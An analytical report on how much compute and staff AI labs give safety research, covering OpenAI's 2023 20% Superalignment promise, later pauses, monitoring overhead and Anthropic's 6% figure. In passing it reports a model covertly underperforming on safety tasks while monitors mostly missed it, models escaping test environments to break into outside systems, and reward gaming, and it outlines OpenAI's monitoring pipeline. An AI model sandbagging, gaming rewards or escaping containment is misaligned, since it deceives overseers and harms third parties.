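Labs already use agents for some safety work. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, one of the company's three main methods is to have agents try to provoke misaligned behaviour. In interpretability, agents can describe features and group them into circuits for a few cents at a time. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes a system that would let a doctor or other expert question a model's behaviour and request a correction without knowing how the model works inside.

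There is good evidence that AI can speed up research, but safety research may not speed up as much as other research. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of graded items when coding work looked like capabilities research, but only about 10% when matched work looked like safety research. If every attempt uses the same amount of compute, a lab would need about 1.6 times as much to complete the same number of safety items. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance, so a lab could use compute on poor work without realising it.

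Someone also has to decide whether the results are right. If checking one experiment takes an hour, checking a thousand a day would take 125 people working eight hours each. Agents can do some of the checking, and a proxy task with a clear score makes that easier. But Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers who optimize too hard for a score can end up exploiting its flaws. That risk would be greater with a thousand agents, because they would optimize much harder than a small team.

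### What limits each kind of work

| Work | What more compute would buy |
|---|---|
| Probes and steering patterns | Very little; good examples and a well-chosen question matter more |
| SAEs on small open models | Little for one study, since each costs tens of dollars |
| Suites and cross-layer transcoders for frontier models | More layers and rarer features, for teams with access to the model |
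| A complete explanation of a frontier model | Necessary progress, but current methods might fail at any budget |
| Research by AI agents | More experiments, until checking them becomes the limit |

The first row needs a qualification for the largest models. A probe takes almost no compute, but to train one, a researcher still needs a running copy of the model with its activations available. Running a frontier model may take many chips that the lab could otherwise use to serve customers or train a successor. A team investigating a new model shortly before release can therefore be short of compute even when every method it uses takes little.

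## What became of OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute?

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ten months later, it closed the team it had created for this work. People who worked on or closely with the team put its share at 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, and there is good evidence that it got much less than its members expected. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the promise, because the wording allows several readings. On the narrowest, the company has until July 2027 to deliver.

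### The wording of July 2023

In *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), OpenAI announced a new team co-led by Ilya Sutskever, its cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. In the opening summary, OpenAI said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to solving superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intent.

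The team's plan needed a lot of compute. It wanted to build an automated researcher about as good at alignment work as a person, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up the work. It would also use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, and automate the search for problems in a model's behaviour and, through interpretability research, in its internal workings. To check its tests, it would train misaligned models and see whether the tests caught them. A shortage of compute would limit a team with this plan much more than one that worked mainly with probes.

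The two versions of the promise differ on who would get the compute. In the summary, "this effort" comes right after the new team, so it seems to mean the team's work. In the body, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but added that it expected many teams to contribute. Both versions give the compute the same purpose, which is narrower than safety in general. OpenAI described the team's work as an addition to its existing work to make current models like ChatGPT safer and to reduce other risks, such as misuse and disinformation.

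Others soon repeated the promise without its limits. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #14* described a team with 20% of OpenAI's compute. The South China Morning Post wrote of 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", wording that could include chips the company hadn't bought yet.

### The team's ten months

In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and reinstated him within days after a staff revolt. Sutskever, a board member, had voted to fire him. Kahn (2024) writes in the Fortune report *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that Sutskever never returned to work at OpenAI afterward. With him gone, according to Kahn's sources, the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute.

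OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. In posts on 17 May, Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". He also said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members within the company.

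Leike's posts are strong evidence that his team was short of compute, because he led the team and spoke under his own name. They are weaker evidence about whether OpenAI kept its promise. As Fortune quoted them, they give no figures and describe an intermittent shortage, and Leike had just left over a dispute.

Kahn's report appeared four days later and drew on about six anonymous people who knew the team's work. They said that researchers had a quarterly compute budget and could request "flex" compute for new projects that came up between budget meetings. According to them, the Superalignment team's regular budget was far below what it had expected, and OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati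 and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn. Quartz repeated these findings the same month, but it relied on Kahn's report, so it isn't independent evidence.

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, but another said the team had had problems from the start. The second account is more damaging for OpenAI because it would mean the power struggle only worsened an existing shortage.

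The team did produce research, including experiments published in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But one of Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. The team's study of SAEs trained on GPT-4 is consistent with this, since Gao and colleagues said compute constraints cut short their largest run. This is weak evidence, though, because many research groups with plenty of compute could say the same.

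Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike on X. They thanked him and described an approach to safety that put more weight on testing models under development and less on theories about future ones. The parts that Kahn quotes don't address compute.

All of Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity in the company, or both. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, under which they could lose vested equity. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's equity and was changing the paperwork. Because of those terms, we can infer little from other former employees' silence about whether the team had enough compute.

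### What the 20% could mean

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% to 2% for the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, used 100 units in the first year, and then tripled its compute every year. These numbers are invented, but the growth rate is realistic because, by Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 are about three times its 2025 budget.

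| Year | Compute available | 20 units in total | 20 units every year | 20% of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) | 20 |
| 2 | 300 | 5 (1.7%) | 20 (6.7%) | 60 |
| 3 | 900 | 5 (0.6%) | 20 (2.2%) | 180 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 5 (0.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 540 |
| All four | 4,000 | 20 (0.5%) | 80 (2%) | 800 |

Under the most generous reading of the promise, safety research would get 40 times as much compute as under the narrowest. Many people had the generous reading in mind, but it doesn't fit the words "secured to date", which limit the promise to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

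The other two readings both fit. If "compute" meant a number of chips, setting aside a fifth of them for four years would provide 20 units every year. If it meant an amount of computation, spreading a fifth of it evenly over four years would provide 5 units a year. "Secured" is also ambiguous, since it might include chips that OpenAI had under contract but hadn't received.

If safety research gets a tiny share of OpenAI's compute in 2026, that alone doesn't break the promise, because the promised amount is fixed while the total keeps growing. The same arithmetic weakens one of Kahn's findings. His sources said that the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. But at 5 units a year, a team that lasted ten months would have received only about 4 of the 100 units even if OpenAI had been exactly on schedule.

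But OpenAI's growth made the promise easier to keep, so it doesn't excuse the refusals. In the illustration, 5 units were 5% of OpenAI's compute in the first year and 1.7% in the second. A company that gave nothing for three years could still deliver all 20 units in the fourth with 0.7% of that year's compute. That would satisfy the narrowest reading of the promise, but would help little with research that was supposed to solve the problem within the same four years. The ambiguity doesn't excuse OpenAI much either, because the company chose the wording and, if Kahn's source is right, didn't explain it even to the people whose work depended on it.

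### The 2024 restatement

In July 2024, five members of the US Senate (2024) wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. They first asked whether the company planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was giving.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), he said OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. He also wrote that the company had always intended the commitment to cover safety work across OpenAI, not just one team. Because Kwon said OpenAI would keep the promise, the senators' request for the actual percentage no longer applied,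 and OpenAI gave no figure for what it had delivered so far.

Altman posted a shorter version the next day, which NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* reproduces. He wrote that, "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

| Statement | 20% of what | For what | Over what period |
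|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | Compute secured by then | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| Senators, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | AI safety research | Not stated |
| Kwon, July 2024 | Compute secured by July 2023 | AI safety across the company | Multiple years |
| Altman, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | Not stated |

Critics answered that OpenAI had redefined the promise. OpenAI has a reasonable defence about who would get the compute, since it wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement's summary suggested that the compute was for the new team, and I know of no OpenAI statement that corrected this impression before the team closed.

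The critics have a stronger case about the purpose of the compute. In 2023, OpenAI promised it for superintelligence alignment, which the company distinguished from its work on current products. The new wording, "safety efforts," could cover almost anything called safety, including the routine filters and monitors that belong to safety operations. OpenAI later said that safety reasoning had used up to 16% of compute in some launches. Counting that compute would take OpenAI most of the way to 20% without any new research. The new wording would also let OpenAI count its 2026 monitoring, and any compute it shifted to safety that year raises the same question of what counts.

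Altman's version was in one way more generous than the original, because it left out "secured to date". Read literally, it commits OpenAI to 20% of its current compute, a huge amount, shown in the last column of the illustration. Altman was more likely abbreviating, since Kwon's letter kept the limit. But The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported the post as a renewed pledge of at least 20% of the company's computing resources, which spread the looser version again.

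### The figure of 1% to 2%

For almost two years, there was no public estimate of how much compute the team had received. The New Yorker published one in April 2026, in an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Tech Brew's summary, the team got only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware.

A longer extract appears in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. The figure of 1% to 2% came from four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. A researcher on the team said that most of its compute was on the oldest cluster. Some researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better chips for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this, but the extract includes no objection from the company to the 1% to 2% figure.

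The team closed within a year, so the first row of the illustration is the relevant comparison. In that row, 1% to 2% of compute is 1 to 2 units, while the narrowest reading called for 5 and the middle one for 20. The gap is smaller if compute grew during the year instead of jumping at the end. If it grew smoothly from 100 units a year to 300, the first year's total would be about 180 units, and 1% to 2% of that is 1.8 to 3.6 units. On the narrowest reading, the team would still have been behind an even schedule, though possibly not by very much. On the middle reading, it would have received less than a fifth of what OpenAI owed it.

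The team's true share of compute could be smaller if its chips were older than the rest of the company's. An Nvidia A100, a common chip from 2020, has about a third of the peak speed of its successor, the H100. If a team had 2% of a company's chips, all of them A100s, and the rest of the company used H100s, the team would have about 0.6% of the available FLOP. Nobody has published which chips the team used or whether the 1% to 2% counts chips, hours or operations, so this possibility only makes the figure less certain.

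Farrow and Marantz also report that when Leike complained about the shortage, Murati told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. If this is accurate, it suggests that at least one senior executive didn't have the narrowest reading in mind. Under that reading, the team would have received 5% of the company's compute for a year and a falling share after that, which would have been feasible. Calling the promise unrealistic makes more sense if it meant a fifth of the company's chips, or a fifth of all the chips it would have in future.

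The promise had been useful to OpenAI. The magazine valued the promised compute at potentially more than $1 billion, and Leike told its reporters that the new team was "a pretty effective retention tool". In the summary of its announcement, OpenAI stated the promise and then invited researchers to apply. The main complaint from thezvi is that people made decisions because of an offer that was OpenAI's own idea, and then heard that it had never been realistic. That complaint holds on any reading of the 20%, as long as the researchers' expectations were reasonable, and OpenAI's wording gave them good grounds for those expectations.

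A billion dollars would also have paid for a lot of interpretability research. Spread evenly over four years, it comes to $250 million a year. Training the team's largest SAE cost about $220,000, as estimated earlier, so one year's money would pay for more than 1,000 such runs, not counting the cost of running GPT-4. The previous section gave reasons to doubt that this would have been the best use of the money, but a team with even a few per cent of that budget would not have needed to stop its largest run early.

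OpenAI's comments to the magazine did little to clarify what it now counts as safety research. Altman said that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". According to Tech Brew, when the reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, which concerns risks to humanity's survival, a representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." An offhand reply is poor evidence of how the company spends its compute, but it fits poorly with a promise whose stated purpose was to prevent superintelligent AI from disempowering or destroying humanity.

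### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Several of the people involved testified under oath in April and May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who cofounded the company, argued that its leaders had abandoned its charitable mission. Named witnesses described the importance of the team's work and its closure, but the available accounts of their testimony do not mention the 20%.

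Sutskever co-led the team and, by Kahn's account, was the person best placed to win compute for it, so he would have been an ideal witness. AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026) reports testimony that the team was doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", but gives no compute figure. The published pages of *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, don't give one either. In them, Sutskever said he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, which neither supports nor contradicts the claim that the team was short of chips.

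Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the company had become less focused on research and more on products. Under cross-examination, she acknowledged that commercial AI products needed large amounts of compute, but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The Mendocino Voice (2026) also reports her saying that she learned at the end of 2024 that the Superalignment team would close. According to news reports from the time, the team closed in May 2024. Those reports are more reliable on the date than testimony given two years later or a journalist's summary of it.

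Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, gave some support to OpenAI's side. He testified that other teams were doing some of the two dissolved teams' research, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. This makes it more plausible that compute for superintelligence alignment could have gone to people outside the original team, but Lopatto and Field don't report him saying how much compute those teams received.

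The court had little reason to look further into the promise, because Musk's claims were about OpenAI's nonprofit origins. ABC News reported that the judge warned lawyers not to let questions about AI's dangers sidetrack them. According to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, the advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. OpenAI's victory therefore doesn't show that it kept its promise to the Superalignment team.

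### How far to trust each source

| Evidence | Kind of source | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement of July 2023 | Public text | A fixed base, a four-year period and a purpose | No schedule or unit of measurement |
| Leike's posts | Named witness | A shortage of compute in early 2024 | No figures |
| Kahn's sources | About six anonymous witnesses | Repeated refusals and a budget far below 20% | Unclear what was due by May 2024 |
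| The New Yorker's sources | Four anonymous witnesses | A share of 1% to 2%, mostly on old chips | Unclear how they measured the total |
| Kwon's letter and Altman's post | Company statements | OpenAI's continued acceptance of a 20% promise | No account of delivery |
| Sutskever, Campbell and Kolter | Named witnesses under oath | The team's importance and closure | Nothing on the 20% |

The two sets of anonymous witnesses may overlap, so there may be fewer than ten people in total. They also had similar interests, since most people would like their own team to have more chips. Members of the team would know what they requested and received, so their account of the refusals is more reliable than their estimate of the company's total compute. The 1% to 2% figure could therefore easily be off by a factor of two, but the true share is very unlikely to have been 20%.

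OpenAI could settle most of the remaining dispute by publishing, with units, how much compute it had secured by 5 July 2023 and how much of that it has used for superintelligence alignment in each year since.

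## How much do the labs say they give safety now?

The clearest published figure comes from Anthropic, which reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. OpenAI has said that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% of the compute for the model use it covers. One of its executives has also said that 5% to 10% of compute moved from training new models to safety. Both companies paused some training in 2026 and moved staff to safety or security. The three figures measure different things, and none is the share of a company's total compute that goes to safety research.

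### One lab, many percentages

A hypothetical lab uses 1,000 units of compute in a year, 600 to serve customers and 400 for research and training. It uses 12 of those 400 units for safety experiments, 20 for monitoring its research runs, and 48 for training that shapes how its models behave.

| What the lab counts as safety | Units | Share of all compute | Share of research and training |
|---|---|---|---|
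| Safety experiments | 12 | 1.2% | 3% |
| Experiments and monitoring | 32 | 3.2% | 8% |
| Experiments, monitoring and behaviour training | 80 | 8% | 20% |

All six percentages are accurate, so a critic could truthfully say the lab gives safety 1.2% while the company truthfully says 20%. Interpretability research would have to draw on the 12 units in the first row.

A lab's safety figure can also look large because of what it is compared with or what counts as safety. Suppose a lab has 1,000 units of compute and uses 20 of them to monitor 100 units of work. It could truthfully report that monitoring adds 20% to the work it covers, although monitoring takes only 2% of the lab's compute. If the lab then announces that it has moved another 20 units from training new models to safety, it could report the move as 2% of all its compute or 5% of its research and training compute. If all 20 units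 go into more monitoring, the safety experiments still get 12.

### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is the incident in which models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped from a sealed-off test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The second is preliminary evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI hadn't yet released, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber risk in the company's safety policy.

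The pause was fairly narrow. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the post appeared, but smaller training runs and tests went ahead. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after the post.

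Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, wrote that the company had shifted resources towards safety. A pause in training frees chips, but a company can use them for safety experiments, other research or customers, so a pause alone doesn't shift resources to safety. OpenAI didn't state in its post how it divided the chips among these uses.

According to the post, OpenAI required stronger isolation for work with its most capable models after the incident, and a significant number of jobs had to wait until engineers had moved them into the new environments. OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work. For a team whose experiments can't otherwise run, that priority could help more than a larger budget, but the advantage lasts only until everyone else's work has moved too.

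The investigation itself probably took little compute by OpenAI's standards. Experts told Fortune that it likely cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is 0.03% of the roughly $50 billion of compute OpenAI has committed to in 2026.

### What the 20% for monitoring measures

The post puts the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model, whereas training updates its parameters. Fortune lost this distinction when it described an additional 20% burden on aspects of training.

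In reinforcement learning, a model first makes many attempts at a task, and the developer then updates its parameters according to how well the attempts went. Only the attempts are inference. If they took 70% of a run's compute, a 20% monitoring overhead on inference would add 14% to the run's total compute. OpenAI also says the overhead varies substantially between jobs, so the 20% is a rough average. Since 7 August, the monitoring requirement described earlier has also covered all of Astra's work with tools. The requirement doesn't cover pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text.

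The system's classifiers check the model's activations at every token the model writes and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators use more compute and examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

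If the first stage uses as little compute as the probes described earlier, the investigators must use nearly all of the 20%. Anthropic's two-stage system for customer traffic adds only about 1%, so OpenAI's investigators probably review a larger share of cases or read much longer records for each one.

Under this report's definitions, all of this counts as safety operations rather than research. It is still a real expense, and The Next Web reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for it.

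### The 5% to 10% that moved

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in September 2026 that 5% to 10% of compute had moved from training new models to safety. Of OpenAI's figures, this one comes closest to showing how much compute the company gives safety, but it is hard to interpret.

A shift of 5% of a lab's compute to safety doesn't show how much safety gets in total. A lab that went from 1% to 6% and a lab that went from 15% to 20% have both moved 5% of their compute, but the second lab now gives safety more than three times as large a share.

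The amount of compute moved also depends on what the percentage refers to. Five to ten per cent of everything OpenAI uses would be worth $2.5 billion to $5 billion a year at its 2026 commitments. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only about 7% of OpenAI's total compute in 2024, so a shift of 5% to 10% of the total would have used most or all of that compute. Unless final runs have grown a lot since then, either Chen meant a smaller total or "training new models" includes the many experiments that come before a final run. If the total was the compute for training new models, the amount moved could be several times smaller.

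Monitoring could account for much of the shift. At an overhead of 20%, monitoring a quarter to a half of a lab's compute would use about 5% to 10% of the total, the same range as Chen's. The match may be a coincidence, but a lab could make a shift of this size without running any new safety experiments.

OpenAI also reportedly moved production engineers to security. Security work keeps intruders out and prevents models from getting out. It is necessary for running dangerous models, but it is different from studying how a model works or why it misbehaves.

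OpenAI probably has the records to give a better answer. *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (Constantin, 2026) summarises measurements the company published on 6 September of how its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Since the company can track each researcher's use, it could presumably add up the figures for its safety researchers. OpenAI presented these measurements as a kind of transparency that should eventually be mandatory.

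On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". That makes the missing figure more important.

### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which appeared on 17 September, proposes that each lab report how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the lab allocates compute. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in the sample week went to safety work. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI itself.

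Unlike OpenAI's figures, Anthropic's figure is a level with a stated total and period. Anthropic also treated borderline cases cautiously, counting as capability work anything that advanced safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's warning that compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people.

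Training, research and internal use cost Anthropic at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $230 million a week. If the 6% for safety is a share of that same compute, it comes to about $14 million a week, enough to train Google's first Gemma Scope suite 100 times at the prices used here. Since that compute was about two thirds of Anthropic's total, safety's share of the total would be roughly 4%. Both estimates assume that the $5.93 billion covers the same compute as the 6% figure, but it probably includes some internal use of Claude that Anthropic wouldn't call AI research.

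The 12% is safety's share of the compute used for research done by AI, while the 6% is its share of all research compute. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that between 6% and 12% went to safety depending on the type of research, so a reader might mistake 12% for the upper end of a range. If research done by AI took a quarter of all research compute, for example, safety's share of the other three quarters must have been 4% for the average to be 6%. One likely reason for the difference is that large training runs use a great deal of compute and count almost entirely as capability work.

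Ghaffary also described the money as going to "safety monitoring", whereas Soni and Business Today both wrote "safety work". In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its main internal platform and screened every action before it took effect. If the 6% included that screening, less would be left for experiments.

A single week is also a small sample, and the company picked it. The share depends on what else was running. In the invented lab, halting 100 units of training would raise the share for safety experiments from 3% to 4% if the freed chips stood idle, even though the lab did no more safety research than before. A month with a large training run would lower the share. Anthropic plans to publish the measures regularly, which would mostly solve this problem.

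In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks. He counted informing the public and arguing for regulation, which take hardly any compute, so the phrase doesn't contradict the 6%, though few readers would have guessed that figure from it.

### Anthropic's pauses

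Anthropic disclosed its own pauses on 31 August, after its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several measures, and some of them predate those incidents:

- In February, it threw away three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards.
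- In April, it froze changes to its production reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring rules on which it trains models, for roughly a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them.
- After the July incidents, it paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own.
- It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August.

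Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, but according to Anthropic, the pause covered only higher-risk environments.

Some of these measures use compute that would never be counted in a safety share. For example, Anthropic presumably recorded the three discarded days as ordinary training when they happened, but it lost their whole value because it judged the result unsafe. A lab's spending on safety research can therefore understate what it gives up for safety. A lab can also give up a lot this way and still leave its safety researchers short of chips.

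The same post says that Anthropic redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left pretraining and reinforcement learning for a time to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. This was a real sacrifice for the business, but it was mostly over by the time the public heard about it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported the reassignments in the present tense, alongside the response to the incidents, but the effort began in April, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs by early summer.

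### The six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced a larger change. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

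This is better evidence of a change in priorities than the April reassignments, in which the engineers came mostly from product teams. The people moving now come from the teams that make models more capable, so the move slows capabilities work as well as adding to safety work. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

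However, the number of researchers studying safety will rise by less than the total, because two of the four destinations, monitoring and safeguards, are largely operations, and security is a separate field. Mathur's report describes highly restricted computing clusters and more than 18,000 security problems that Anthropic found and fixed, which suggests that a good part of the effort is going to security.

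The reassignment costs much less than the compute. At the $200,000 a year assumed earlier per researcher, 100 people cost $20 million a year, about as much as ten days of Anthropic's estimated safety compute. The company surely pays senior staff several times that rate. But people who know how to train frontier models are scarce, and moving them may do more for safety than you would expect from the cost.

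As with OpenAI's pause, the delay doesn't show how the chips were used. Anthropic told investors in a filing quoted by Tom's Hardware that "customer demand exceeds available compute", so it could sell any capacity the postponed run freed. If it gave that capacity to alignment experiments instead, publishing the amount would make its case much stronger.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports another measure, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a newly trained model for research on future ones. The wait applies to every new model, whereas the six weeks are a single delay. The same report says that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, but also that it has kept releasing new models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the company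 has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He may well be right, but the delays are easier to confirm than how much revenue or lead the company lost through them.

### Filings and the other labs

Companies that sell shares to the public have to describe their costs and risks. Anthropic's draft prospectus, filed in June, devoted about 80 of its 261 pages of main text to risks but gave no figure for safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, which drew on a Reuters report. Anthropic wrote that the returns on safety investments were unclear and that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers. It also described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as necessary to stay competitive.

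The public version of Anthropic's IPO filing, dated 26 October, doesn't disclose how the company divides its compute, as Tom's Hardware noted. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. This may be the same delay Amodei described a month later.

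*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the filing, concludes that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But the tone of a prospectus is weak evidence of how a company behaves, since its purpose is to sell shares and investors tend to dislike large costs without clear returns. The absence of a figure for safety's share is more informative, because Anthropic had measured that share for at least one week by September and so knows how to produce one.

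OpenAI has filed only confidentially, and Sam Altman has said its own listing won't happen this year.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published a share comparable to Anthropic's, although a figure in a technical report or a talk would be easy to miss. Google DeepMind has reported how much compute it used for particular projects, such as the first Gemma Scope suite, but these figures don't show how much Google gives safety overall. Ghaffary reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg thinks labs should rely on independent evaluators and advisers to make sure their models are safe. Such evaluators could measure a lab's safety share if the lab let them see its records.

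### What an outsider could check

| Figure | Kind | Measured against | Records needed to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: about 20% for monitoring | Running cost | The inference it covers | Compute use by job |
| OpenAI: 5% to 10% moved | One-time shift | Unclear | Compute use before and after |
| OpenAI: two-week pause | One-time delay | Calendar time | Logs of training runs |
| Anthropic: 6% and 12% | Levels for one week | Research compute, and the part used by AI-run research | Compute use and the rules for sorting it |
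| Anthropic: about 150 engineers | Temporary shift | A count of people | Staff records |
| Anthropic: dozens of staff, then over 100 more | Shift with no stated end | A count of people | Staff records |
| Anthropic: six-week delay | One-time delay | An internal schedule | Plans from before the delay |

The public can't check any row directly. Release dates are public but planned dates are not, so outsiders can't tell a six-week delay for safety from a run that was late anyway. Claims about staff are somewhat easier to check, because more than 100 people know whether they changed jobs and some of them will eventually talk. Compute shares are the hardest to check because, as with OpenAI's Superalignment team, people who know what one team received may not know the company's total.

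Anthropic's answer is to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access like that of its own risk staff. Anthropic says they will monitor key metrics such as those in its September post, which would include the safety share. Amodei says the company had begun working with them by the end of November. But thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

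Secrecy shouldn't be a serious obstacle for this number. An evaluator would need to see how much compute each project used, and a sample of projects from each category to judge whether the company had sorted them fairly. The published result could be a single percentage, which would reveal little about how the company trains its models.

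## What do staff, headcounts and outside reviewers show?

An outside count from March 2026 found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 people at four leading labs, or about 3%. The count probably missed many safety staff, but even a large correction would leave them a small minority. Since OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, staff who have resigned or complained in public have mostly objected to the pace of development or to their company's decision-making or culture, and few have mentioned compute. Outside reviewers have given the labs poor marks for safety but have written little about the resources the labs devote to it.

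### Counting safety staff

The labs don't publish the number of people who work on safety. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) reports a count by Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI declined to provide figures. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages for people doing safety-related work. It identified 373 people working full time on safety, 119 of them at Anthropic.

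Three of the companies said the estimates were too low, but none gave a better number. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks from advanced AI as their day job. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind described its own as extensive. xAI didn't reply.

The objections are plausible, but the method has errors in both directions:

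| Feature of the count | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Some staff have no public profile, or one that doesn't mention safety | Safety staff too low |
| Some people work on safety for only part of their time | Safety work too low |
| Glass.ai included bug-bounty participants and fellows on temporary contracts | Safety staff too high |
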